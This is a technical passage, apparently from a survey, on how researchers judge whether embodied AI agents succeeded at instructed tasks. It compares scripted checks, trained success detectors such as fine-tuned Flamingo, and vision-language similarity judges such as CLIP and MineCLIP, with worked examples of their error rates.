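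Action checks examine the agent's keyboard and mouse input. For the instruction "jump", a program can check whether the agent pressed the jump key. This doesn't confirm that the character left the ground, because the key may do nothing while a menu is open. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore sometimes require both a particular key press or mouse click and particular on-screen text.

They also tested agents on still images, without running the game. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "jump", and the program checks whether it responds with the right key. This is fast and gives an early indication of whether training is working, but the results do not reliably predict success on longer tasks, because an agent that can choose the right key may still be unable to find the spaceship.

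The tasks that a program can score this way over-represent menus, pick-ups and other events that leave a visible sign on the screen, compared with what people ask for. An average over them could therefore be misleading about an agent's ability. In *SIMA 2*, at least, the new agent had about twice the old one's success rate both on automatically scored tasks and on tasks scored by people. This supports using the checks to compare those two agents, though it doesn't show that any particular verdict was right.

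Scripted checks can also help create new tasks. The SIMA 2 team ran its checks over all its recordings of human play to find moments when someone had completed a goal. It then paired each moment with a nearby saved state to make a new task, and discarded tasks that people could not finish in time. A check that passes too easily would create tasks that end before the player has done what the instruction asks.

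### Did the agent follow the instruction?

As with the carrot and the cutting board, a check can correctly detect what happened and still pass an agent that ignored the instruction. Experimenters deal with this mostly through how they design the task rather than how they write the check.

One method is to add distractors, objects that the agent should leave alone. DeepMind used them to test whether agents could handle an orange duck after training in a world without orange ducks. Whenever the instruction was to lift the orange duck, the room also contained a duck of another colour, so the agent had to recognise the colour as well as the object.

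Distractors work best when touching one causes immediate failure, a rule that Abi Raad and colleagues apply in many of their research tasks. An agent that ignores colour and lifts the two ducks in random order passes half the time under this rule, but every time without it, because it eventually lifts the right duck. However, the rule also fails an agent that picks up the wrong duck, puts it down and fetches the right one, even though a person who had asked for the duck might be satisfied.

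Another method is to test several instructions from the same starting state. If four instructions require outcomes that exclude one another, an agent that ignores language can satisfy at most one of them in any attempt, so its average success rate over the four can't exceed 25%. In practice the average can be higher because the outcomes often overlap. For example, an agent may wander close to the door while doing something else.

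Experimenters can measure that figure with an agent that receives no language, like the one that scored 11% in No Man's Sky. DeepMind ran this control on the six Playhouse probe tasks, along with an agent that received language but no images.

| Task | People | Main agent | Imitation only | Imitation, no language | Imitation, no vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 84% | 69% | 35% | 19% | 17% |
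| Lift | 93% | 79% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Position | 65% | 37% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Colour | 73% | 57% | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Existence | 80% | 72% | 59% | 3% | 56% |
| Count | 85% | 28% | 27% | 2% | 28% |

The fairest comparison is between the three imitation agents, which differ only in their inputs. On Position, the agent with both language and vision scored 14% and the one without language scored 12%. With standard errors of up to three points, those results are indistinguishable. Habit could explain nearly all of the 14%, so that score alone doesn't show that the agent sometimes followed the instruction.

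The agent without vision is just as useful as a baseline for the questions. It scored 56% on Existence, where about half the correct answers are "yes", and 28% on Count, where the most common answers are zero, one and two. DeepMind's main agent, which could see the room, also scored 28% on Count, so on this evidence it was no better at counting objects than an agent that guessed.

Abi Raad and colleagues found that the SIMA agent did significantly better than the language-blind control in all seven worlds they tested. They conclude that their agent uses language and that plausible habits are not enough to solve their tasks. Both conclusions seem sound, but the control does not validate the checks. An agent that responds to the word "cube" but lifts the wrong one of two cubes will pass a carelessly written check and beat the language-blind agent.

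The same project also tests whether agents adapt when their instructions change. The agent receives one goal, and a second instruction interrupts it before it finishes. The check is for the second goal. This catches agents that choose a plan based on the first instruction or the room's layout and stick to it despite the new instruction.

### Stopping when the task is done

Many of these checks end the episode at the first sign of success, so they don't record what the agent does next. An agent that opens and closes menus at random will eventually open the right one, and a check that stops at the first matching text will count this as a success. *SIMA 2* describes three changes to the project's tests that make it harder to pass by chance.

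For suitable tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opens the exosuit menu has to wait there to pass and fails if it just flicks through menus. This makes sense for text that stays until the player does something, but would make less sense for a pick-up message that fades by itself, because the agent can't control how long it lasts.

Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. This tests whether the agent recognises that it has finished, which matters to a user who wants to give another instruction. The third change is a much larger set of chained tasks, in which each instruction arrives once the agent has completed the previous one. The agent must complete every step to pass. If it succeeds on each step 70% of the time, independently, it completes a chain of three about 34% of the time (0.7³).

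SIMA 1 scores lower on the new tests than on the original ones because the new tests count some of its former successes as failures. The agent has not become worse, so its scores from the two suites are not comparable. Some of SIMA 2's training examples include time steps with no action, which the team added so that the agent would keep still after completing a task. The stillness rule rewards this behavior. That is reasonable, but part of the gap between the two agents may come from SIMA 2's training to stop after finishing rather than from greater skill at the tasks.

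Chaining also compounds errors in the checks. If each check misses 5% of real completions, a perfect agent finishes a chain of five instructions only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), because the next instruction never arrives after a miss.

### Checks written or applied by a language model

Writing checks by hand limits how many tasks a project can have, so some researchers use a language model instead. The model can judge success from a text description of the simulator's state, or it can write the check as code.

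Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent that acts by writing programs. After each program runs, GPT-4 receives the task and a description of the agent's state, including its inventory, and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests what to change. Without this self-verification step, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items.

That result shows that the agent benefits greatly from having some check, since it otherwise has no good way to decide whether to retry a task or move on. It doesn't show how often the verdicts are right. The paper mentions one kind of mistake, in which the model doesn't recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent has killed a spider. A human player who knows that spiders drop string would easily make the connection.

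A text description also limits what the model can judge. An inventory can show that the agent has used up its planks, but not whether the result looks like a house. Voyager doesn't process images, so for building tasks people looked at the structures and provided the criticism.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. A language model invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes the code for them, including the function that decides success. Programmers no longer have to anticipate each task, but the model must now make the same kind of arbitrary choices as in the cube example. If the task is to cross a bridge and the generated function tests only whether the robot has moved ten metres forward, a robot that falls off and rolls that far along the ground will pass.

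Such a function can run without errors and look sensible but still give wrong results, so the best test is to try it on attempts with known outcomes. Recordings of people are a good source of likely successes. In one of the SIMA 2 datasets, players could end an episode when they believed they had completed the task, so a check that fails many of those episodes should be reviewed. Attempts at other instructions in the same world should mostly fail, so running the check on them gives a rough test for false passes.

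With thousands of generated checks, experimenters would have to review a sample. If they examined 100 at random and found 10 faulty, the true share of faulty checks would probably be between about 5% and 18%. They would also need to know whether each faulty check never passes, which wastes a task, or passes too easily, which can reward the wrong behaviour.

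## Detectors trained on human labels

Scripted checks need new code for each kind of task, and human raters need time to score every video. A detector trained on videos that people have already rated could avoid both problems, since it accepts any recording and any instruction as input. But people will ask for things that no rater has scored, so the detector also has to judge success on instructions unlike those in its training data.

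Du and colleagues tested this in 2023 with SuccessVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). They cut rated episodes into short clips, attached a yes/no question to each, and trained a vision-language model to answer the questions.

### From rater marks to questions and answers

Du and colleagues take the success and failure marks that annotators placed in STS videos and turn them into training examples in five steps.

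1. They combine the raters' verdicts. The majority decides whether the episode succeeded. If it did, the point of success is the median of the frames marked by the raters who saw a success.
2. They label the frames. Every frame after the point of success also counts as successful, unless the agent undoes the task.
3. They cut the episode into clips of 211 frames that don't overlap, and keep one frame per second. At 30 frames per second, this leaves eight frames per clip.
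4. They turn the instruction into a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"
5. They set the answer to "yes" if the clip ends in successful frames, and to "no" otherwise.

For example, five raters might watch an attempt to touch a candle with a pillow. Two mark a failure, and three mark a success at frames 190, 200 and 450. The episode counts as a success, and the median places that success at frame 200, in the first clip (frames 0 to 210). The mean would be frame 280, in the second clip, because of the one late mark.

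Some of the resulting answers are not supported by the frames the model sees. If the pillow touches the candle only between frames 185 and 205, the sampled frames 180 and 210 miss the touch, but the answer for the first clip is still "yes". The answer for the second clip is also "yes", even if the agent has dropped the pillow and walked away by then. This is harmless for the cactus, which stays beside the sofa, but for the candle it may teach the model to answer "yes" for clips that show what usually follows a touch, such as a pillow lying nearby.

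The model is the three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model already trained on large amounts of text, images and video. The clips have eight frames because Flamingo was originally trained on clips of that length. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on the new examples. They updated the layers that process images and pass visual information to the language model, but froze the language layers. They expected freezing to help with unfamiliar instructions, presumably because it preserves what the model had learned about words that rarely or never occur in the Playhouse data.

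The Playhouse training set contains 546,887 trajectories, collected between September 2021 and April 2022, from tasks that require the agent to move around and handle objects. The trajectories yield 1,421,111 clips, or about 2.6 each, so a typical trajectory lasts less than 20 seconds.

### A purpose-built judge for comparison

DeepMind had already built a detector specifically for the STS. It takes 32 frames from the whole episode, however long it is, and processes each with ResNet-101, an image-recognition network. A 16-layer transformer then combines the images with the instruction and anything the agent said, and outputs a probability of success.

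The network has a second output, which predicts whether the instruction belongs to the video or comes from another episode. A network that ignored the instruction and passed any video in which an agent neatly put something down would do badly on this task, so training on it encourages the network to use the instruction.

An alternative version uses the same architecture as the Playhouse agents. It processes the episode frame by frame and marks the episode as successful if it classifies any frame as a success.

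Du and colleagues compared the judges on three test sets. The first is a held-out random tenth of the trajectories from the training period. The second contains new agents attempting familiar tasks, including rephrased versions of them. The third contains new agents attempting tasks absent from the training data. The figures are balanced accuracy for whole episodes.

| Judge | Unseen episodes | Unseen agents | Unseen tasks |
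|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flamingo | 83.4% | 85.0% | 59.3% |
| Purpose-built, whole episode | 80.6% | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Purpose-built, frame by frame | 71.7% | 70.4% | not tested |
| Flamingo without fine-tuning | 50% | 50% | 50% |

People score about 88%, because raters disagree. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model and the whole-episode model score within eight points of people, and they do at least as well on new agents as on old ones. A laboratory that keeps producing new agents for a fixed set of tasks may therefore not need to retrain the detector each time.

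### What unseen tasks test

A judge can do well on new agents without understanding instructions in any general way. If the training data contain thousands of attempts to arrange objects in a row, the judge can learn to associate the wording of that instruction with the look of a finished row. A new agent may build the row in a different order, but the finished row looks much the same.

This doesn't work for a task with no training examples. In the third test set, agents have to arrange objects in a square, while the training tasks include only shapes such as arcs and triangles. Other instructions name objects that never occur in training, such as a train engine. Another instruction is "hit the candle using the pillow", although no training instruction contains the word "hit". To judge an attempt at this task, a detector has to treat hitting as similar to touching and apply what it has learned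 about pillows and candles.

The purpose-built judge learned its word representations from the training data, so it had little basis for interpreting "hit", and it scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Flamingo's earlier training data probably included the word many times. Flamingo's score of 59.3% supports Du and colleagues' conclusion that it has some understanding of the instructions. But the two judges also differ in size, architecture and visual training, so the frozen language model may not fully explain the gap.

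A score of 59.3% is still of little practical use. Balanced accuracy determines the difference between the true and false positive rates:

TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The difference is 70 percentage points for new agents on familiar tasks, but 18.6 points on new tasks. If the judge's error rates are the same for two agents, a 20-point gap in their true success rates will appear in the judge's scores as a gap of 14 points on familiar tasks and less than 4 on new ones.

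Low accuracy also makes filtering less effective. Suppose 10% of the episodes in a dataset are real successes, and a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. If the judge is 85% accurate, about 39% of the episodes it passes are real successes. If it is 59.3% accurate, only about 14% are, which is barely better than the 10% without filtering.

### Combining clip verdicts

Under the any-clip rule that Du and colleagues use for the Playhouse, false passes accumulate as episodes get longer. If the judge wrongly passes a fraction p of the clips without a success, and its errors are independent, a failed episode of n clips passes with probability

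1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly passes 2% of clips, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one in a twenty-clip episode is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Such an episode lasts about two minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than the average training episode. For three clips, the chance is about 6%. To keep false passes to 2% of twenty-clip episodes, the judge could wrongly pass only about one clip in a thousand.

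The frame-by-frame judge has even more chances to make a false pass, because one wrongly passed frame is enough to pass the whole episode. On unseen agents it scored 15 points lower than the whole-episode judge. This gap is consistent with false passes accumulating, though the two judges also differ in architecture.

The any-clip rule reduces missed successes. Frames after the point of success also count as successful, so one success can produce several clips with the answer "yes", and the judge only needs to recognise one of them. If the judge misses 30% of such clips and its errors are independent, it misses 9% of the successes that cover two clips.

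The rule for the gear-inserting robot arm counts an episode as a success only if the judge fails the first clip and passes the last. It ignores the clips in between, so longer episodes don't add chances for error. Suppose each clip verdict is right 95% of the time. An episode in which the gear never goes in passes only if the judge is right about the first clip and wrong about the last, which happens about 5% of the time. A real success passes only if both verdicts are right, which happens about 90% of the time.

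This rule works only for end states. A judge that receives the whole episode at once doesn't need a rule, but its frames have to be farther apart. Spread over two minutes and twenty seconds, 32 frames are more than four seconds apart, so a brief touch would usually fall between them.

### Changes of camera and real-world video

For the gear experiments, the robotics team had trained a separate detector for each of six tasks, while Du and colleagues trained one Flamingo model for all six. On recordings from the usual front camera, the separate detectors had balanced accuracies of 97% to 99%, compared with 82% to 96% for the Flamingo model. Both sets of figures may be too high, because the test included the training episodes.

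When the researchers switched to a camera at the back, the separate detectors' scores fell to between 51% and 86%. Flamingo lost less than eight points on any task and now outperformed them on five of the six. Its broad visual training seems to have helped with the new viewpoint, which hurt its performance much less than new tasks in the Playhouse did.

Flamingo's lower accuracy on the usual camera may not have mattered much for filtering. The researchers trained an arm to insert the large gear by imitating only the demonstrations that a filter had marked as successful. The arm succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts with Flamingo as the filter and in 33 with the separate detector, which is too small a difference to show that either filter was better.

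First-person video of people doing everyday activities was harder. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo on clips from the Ego4D dataset. It reached 99% balanced accuracy on the training clips but only 62% on clips from new videos. The negative examples came from just before each action, so the model only had to tell whether the action had happened yet. A detector that also had to recognise failed attempts might do worse.

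### Predicting how many steps remain

A yes/no label doesn't indicate how close a failed attempt came to success. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to predict how many time steps remain until the robot reaches the goal. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 60, the frame at step 48 gets the label 12, so no rater has to mark the videos.

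For an observation o and a goal g, the model gives a probability for each possible number of remaining steps. The average of this distribution is d(o, g), and the detector reports success when

d(o, g) ≤ s

where s is a very small number of steps.

Using the average makes the detector cautious. If the model gives a 90% chance that one step remains and a 10% chance that 40 remain, the average is 4.9 steps. With a threshold of three steps, the detector would not report success, even though the robot is most likely almost finished.

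In one simulated task, a two-armed robot has to push a peg into a socket. When the peg is about to go in, the predictions of how many steps remain cluster around a small number. When the robot lets go too early, the predictions spread out, with some probability on a quick recovery and some on a much longer one.

The same predictions provide a reward for each action:

reward = d(before the action, g) − d(after the action, g)

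The agent receives a reward of 3 for an action that reduces the estimate from 20 steps to 17, and −3 for one that increases it from 17 to 20. It therefore gets feedback throughout the attempt, whereas a success detector alone would reward it only at the end.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly, plausibly because every frame of a demonstration provides a different target, so the model learns to recognise progress as well as completion. They measured how well the robots perform but not how often the detector agrees with people, so its accuracy can't be compared with the 59.3% in the Playhouse.

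In a simulated version of LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, practice with this reward raised success rates by at least half and added less than 2% to the number of episodes. In another experiment, the researchers trained the reward model only on real-world LanguageTable data, then let the agent practise in the simulator. The agent's success rate rose from about 22% to 59%, so the reward was still useful on images that looked different from the training data.

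They also replaced the blocks on a real table with a banana, which did not appear in the LanguageTable data. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, so the robot had to learn a new way of pushing. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. This is good evidence that the reward can help with an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show how often the detector was right, because an agent can learn from a detector that makes many mistakes.

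The simulated results provide less evidence about the success threshold than about the reward. The researchers describe the threshold as a substitute for ground-truth detection in settings that lack it, such as real robots. In the peg task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a bonus to the reward when the simulator's success condition was met.

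If the people giving demonstrations always recover from their mistakes, the model is never trained on a hopeless situation and may give a misleadingly low estimate for one. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest collecting and labelling the robots' own attempts, which would bring back some of the labelling work. They also found that success rates could fall when the robots kept practising after performance had peaked.

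The method works better for judging end states than behaviour over time. The LanguageTable model receives only the current and previous images, which are usually enough to tell whether one block is next to another. To judge "walk around the table", it would also need the earlier frames.

### Goal recognition in simulated households

Some recent agents judge their own progress. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, by Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), describes EUEA, a system for ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, an openly available vision-language model, to recognise objects, plan, predict the effects of actions and decide whether the agent has reached its goal.

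The last of these skills, goal recognition, covers both the whole task and the current subgoal. The agent decides when to move on by judging whether it has completed the subgoal, so a false "yes" can make it leave an unwashed plate in the sink and start looking for a shelf.

EUEA's verdicts were correct 99.4% of the time for whole tasks and 98.6% for subgoals. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 71.8% and 77.4%. These figures are plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy. The training labels come from the benchmark's demonstrations and annotations, not from people rating attempts.

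EUEA's task is also easier than judging a Playhouse video. In Bang and colleagues' setup, the input for judging a whole task includes a log of the agent's actions, the objects involved and whether each action succeeded. If the log shows that the agent washed a plate and then put it on the shelf, the model can infer much of the answer without the images. Du and colleagues' model had to judge success from eight frames and a question.

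Training a model to recognise subgoals did not make it better at recognising completed tasks. Bang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on subgoals, object detection and choosing actions, but not on judging whether a whole task was complete. It scored 83.0% on subgoals. Its whole-task score was 71.8%, unchanged from before fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested EUEA's ALFRED-trained model on LangR, a benchmark set in more realistic-looking simulated homes. It scored 86.6% on goal recognition, compared with 74.6% for the model without fine-tuning and 100% for one trained on LangR. The training therefore transferred to some extent. But LangR's tasks consist of picking up objects and putting them elsewhere, which ALFRED also includes, so the result is more relevant to new surroundings than to new kinds of task. A general-purpose OpenAI model that the researchers didn't train on either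 benchmark scored 95.8% on the same test.

### Transfer to other datasets

A detector can score well on familiar data by recognising patterns specific to that dataset. *I-FailSense* (2025) trained failure detectors on recordings from CALVIN, a simulator with a robot arm and a fixed set of objects. It reports strong results on data from another simulator, but a detector trained only on simulated data had trouble recognising failures in real recordings.

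In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues tested five purpose-built failure detectors, including one trained on CALVIN. On the benchmark's two simulated sources, the five detectors each averaged between 51% and 64% balanced accuracy, with the CALVIN-trained model at 53%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model without task-specific training, averaged 77%.

They also compared each detector with the general-purpose model its developers had fine-tuned, using the same prompts and inputs. All five detectors scored lower than their base models across the thirteen sources with both successes and failures, by margins ranging from a negligible 0.2 points to 8.8 points. Each pair differed only in the fine-tuning, so it probably caused the larger losses.

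One of the detectors, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the episodes in its original test were failures, so labeling every episode a failure would have scored almost the same. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B on 30 successes and 30 failures from the same dataset, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

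Another detector, Guardian, beat its base model on the two sources its developers built, but on the other eleven it averaged 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for the base model.

Chen found a similar pattern with RoboJev, the judge of robot videos. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on new recordings of a familiar robot, but made no clear difference in unfamiliar laboratories.

| Detector | Tested by | Familiar data | New data | What was new | Base model on new data |
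|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flamingo | Du and colleagues | 85.0% | 59.3% | Tasks | 50% |
| EUEA | Bang and colleagues | 99.4% | 86.6% | Simulator | 74.6% |
| Guardian | Navasardyan and colleagues | 79.6% | 59.6% | Data source | 63.9% |
| RoboJev | Chen | 95.2% | 78.2% | Laboratories and robots | 79.4% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and EUEA's figures are plain accuracy. Every detector scored much lower on new data, and only Flamingo and EUEA did better there than their base models. Flamingo's base model did no better than guessing, so almost any useful training would have helped. Stronger base models can lose more accuracy on new data when fine-tuning fits them too closely to one dataset.

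Few of these experiments test unseen tasks separately from unseen surroundings. Chen did so on a small scale by leaving two robot tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, out of the robot-specific training. RoboJev scored 92.5% on 80 attempts at these tasks, and its base model scored 91.3%, a difference of about one attempt. This suggests that RoboJev's performance on these tasks came mostly from the base model rather than the added success labels. Both scores are far above Flamingo's 59.3%, but two tasks on a familiar robot are a much easier test than the range of new instructions in the Playhouse.

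Chen also tried to limit the damage from fine-tuning by adding a penalty, on some of the training data, for moving RoboJev's predictions away from the base model's. Chen compared versions by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. In unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev scored 0.890 with the penalty and 0.847 without it, while the base model scored 0.900. The penalty seems to have preserved most of what the base model could do, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each version comes from a single training run.

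## Vision-language models as judges without task-specific training

Fine-tuning can make a vision-language model less accurate on unfamiliar data, so some researchers use these models as judges without training them on success labels. These researchers either measure how similar the agent's video is to the text of the instruction, or give the video and the instruction to a general-purpose model such as Gemini and ask it whether the agent succeeded.

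Both kinds of judge accept a new instruction without anyone first rating attempts at it. But researchers still need some human ratings or ground-truth labels to choose a threshold, adjust the prompt and measure how often the judge is right.

### Similarity between image and text

Most similarity judges use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on a large set of captioned images moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The trained model can compare any image with any sentence.

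The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings often have 512 numbers or more.

The simplest judge uses the cosine similarity between the image and the description as its score. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) does this for a simulated humanoid robot, with descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A higher cosine means that the image fits the description better, but deciding whether the agent succeeded requires a threshold, and one threshold rarely suits every instruction.

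CLIP's training only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, so it doesn't fix how high the right score should be. In a hypothetical example, the phrase "a room with furniture" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with almost every Playhouse frame, while "a pillow touching a candle" rises from 0.22 to 0.25 when the pillow makes contact. A threshold of 0.28 would pass almost every frame for the first phrase and none for the second.

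### Comparing the instruction with alternatives

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, instead measure how well an image fits the instruction compared with other instructions. They used this method in the Playhouse, for finding objects, lifting them and placing them near other objects. If f(o) is the embedding of the observation o and g(l) is the embedding of the instruction l, both scaled to length 1, the judge computes

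p(o, l) = exp(f(o) · g(l) / τ) / Σ exp(f(o) · g(l′) / τ)

The sum covers the instruction and all the alternatives l′. This formula, a softmax, turns the cosines into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates small differences between the cosines. The observation passes if p(o, l) is greater than a threshold β.

The following hypothetical example uses τ = 0.01.

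| Candidate description | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A pillow touching a candle | 0.29 | 88.0% |
| A book touching a candle | 0.27 | 11.9% |
| A duck on a table | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| A train on a shelf | 0.20 | under 0.1% |

The frame passes with β = 0.8. At a temperature of 0.05, the same cosines would give the first description a probability of 48%, and the frame would fail.

The choice of alternatives matters just as much. Suppose the pillow in this frame is only lying beside the candle. None of the alternatives describes that, so the judge passes the frame. If the list also included "a pillow beside a candle", with a cosine of 0.295, the probability of the first description would fall to about 36%, and the judge would correctly fail the frame.

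Baumli and colleagues draw their alternatives at random from the goals that an agent can achieve in the environment. They keep the same alternatives throughout training so the same observation always gets the same verdict. A random list probably contains many instructions about other objects but few near misses. If so, a high probability may mean little more than that the right objects are in view. A language model could write closer alternatives for each instruction, which Baumli and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

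The softmax cancels anything that raises all of a frame's cosines by the same amount, such as an image style that CLIP matches well with any text. But it preserves the advantage of a description that fits almost every frame. "A room with furniture" would still score higher than most alternatives, so a single value of β may not suit every instruction.

To measure the judge's accuracy, Baumli and colleagues ran it on recorded Playhouse trajectories with known outcomes and calculated precision and the true positive rate at different values of β. Among models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave a better trade-off between the two measures. The three kinds of task suit this judge because an image of the final state often shows whether the agent has succeeded. The judge would be of little use for an instruction such as "walk around the table", because the final image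 wouldn't show the path the agent took.

### Word order, negation and the wording of the prompt

CLIP's training does little to teach the model the difference between "touch the candle with the pillow" and "touch the pillow with the candle", which contain the same words. The wrong captions for an image in training mostly come from unrelated images, so the model can usually find the right caption by matching objects, regardless of how the words fit together.

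An experimenter can test for this by including the reversed instruction among the alternatives. If its cosine is only 0.001 lower than the original's, then at τ = 0.01 the judge gives the original a probability of about 52.5% when comparing the two. Spatial relations such as "right of the yellow candle" cause similar difficulty, and Rocamonde and colleagues list limited spatial reasoning as one cause of the failures they saw.

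Negation is a problem because captions usually describe what is in a picture, not what is missing. The instruction "leave the room without touching the candle" mentions a candle, so a close-up of one may raise the cosine similarity even though it isn't evidence of success. A single image also can't show that the agent avoided the candle earlier.

The phrasing of the goal matters too. Baumli and colleagues compared four ways of phrasing the goal of opening an app on a simulated Android phone, ranging from "Open [TASK]" to "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". Agents trained with the more descriptive prompts performed better. Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because image captions describe states more often than they give commands.

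For the candle task, the instruction would become "a pillow touching a candle". This is closer to a caption, but it leaves out the requirement that the agent cause the contact. If the pillow was already leaning against the candle at the start, the first frame would count as a success.

### The goal-baseline correction

Much of an image's embedding describes things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce their effect, Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline description of the scene in its ordinary state, such as "a humanoid robot". They draw a line through the baseline embedding b and the goal embedding g, and move the image embedding s part of the way towards the nearest point on that line. The reward is

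R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the nearest point on the line and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the reward equals the ordinary cosine. With α = 1, it depends only on how far the image has moved along the line from baseline to goal. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

The correction makes changes during a task easier to detect, but it doesn't put different tasks on the same scale. With α = 1, an image whose projection lands exactly on the baseline gets a reward equal to the cosine between the two descriptions, which depends on their wording.

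CLIP also worked best when the simulation looked fairly realistic. In a standard task where a car must reach the top of a hill, CLIP's scores were a poor guide when the scene was a simple diagram. After Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures and applied the correction, the scores rose more smoothly as the car approached the top.

### MineCLIP

Minecraft's blocky animals and buildings look very different from most of CLIP's training images. In 2022, Fan and colleagues adapted CLIP to the game by training it on YouTube videos, and called the result MineCLIP. The training was specific to Minecraft but not to any task, and it used no success labels.

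They collected more than 730,000 narrated videos, about 33 years of footage, and searched the transcripts for the names of items, blocks and creatures in the game. They drew 640,000 pairs from the matches, each with a clip of up to 16 seconds and the words spoken around that time. The pairs are noisy, since a player who says "now I need a portal" may be nowhere near one, but nobody had to label them.

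MineCLIP processes 16 frames at a time. An image encoder embeds each frame, and a second component combines the results into one embedding for the clip. In one version of the model, this component averages the frame embeddings, so reversing the frames would not change the clip's score. The other version uses a small transformer that takes frame order into account.

Like Baumli and colleagues' judge, MineCLIP compares the instruction with alternatives. For "shear a sheep", these can include "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The last is a useful near miss because it involves the same animal. When the score serves as a reward, Fan and colleagues subtract the probability of a random guess:

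reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the probability of the instruction and N is the number of prompts. With four prompts, a probability of 0.88 gives a reward of 0.63, and anything below 0.25 gives nothing. For objects that don't move, such as a portal, they use the change in P from one step to the next, so that an agent can't keep earning reward by standing still and looking at the object.

Fan and colleagues judge a whole episode by averaging the scores over all its steps. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), which presents a later model of the same type, describes the rule as passing any trajectory whose average is above a threshold. To find the threshold, Fan and colleagues clustered the scores of their test episodes into a high group and a low group, and took the midpoint between the two group averages.

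Averaging can miss a success that comes late. An agent that scores 0.2 for 90% of an episode and 0.9 after reaching its goal averages 0.27. It ranks below an agent that never succeeds but scores a steady 0.3 by keeping a vaguely similar scene in view. Half the episodes in the test were successes, and the clustering may work less well outside it. If an agent almost always fails, the two groups may just be different kinds of failure.

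Fan and colleagues measured agreement with people using the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The first four rows below come from 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories per task, selected by human judges. The other five come from 50 labelled YouTube segments per task, tested against a set of negative examples. All figures are percentages.

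| Task | MineCLIP with frame order | MineCLIP with averaging | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
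| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

Training on Minecraft videos clearly helped on the first four tasks, except for finding an ocean. Fan and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP did well on that task because oceans in the game have a similar texture to real ones.

MineCLIP's near-perfect scores on these tasks are less impressive than they look. The version that ignores frame order did at least as well as the one that uses it, so the test did not require understanding the order of events. A judge that recognised portals, water, holes and carpets would be right most of the time. The human judges may also have left out borderline examples.

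An F1 score is also harder to interpret than balanced accuracy. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that passes everything has 50% precision and a 100% TPR, for an F1 of about 67%. Ordinary CLIP scored below that on two of the first four tasks. If the negative set for "build a house" was the same size as the positive one, both versions of MineCLIP also did worse than a judge that passes everything. Houses vary far more in appearance than portals do, and building one is the kind of creative task for which a scripted check is hardest to write.

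### Prompting a model for a verdict

A generative vision-language model processes the images and the instruction together and produces text. Researchers can ask it a question, such as whether a pillow touched the correct candle, or give it a rubric and ask for a score. A program then extracts the answer and applies a threshold if necessary. The model can relate individual words to parts of the images, whereas a similarity judge compresses the images into one embedding and the instruction into another before comparing them.

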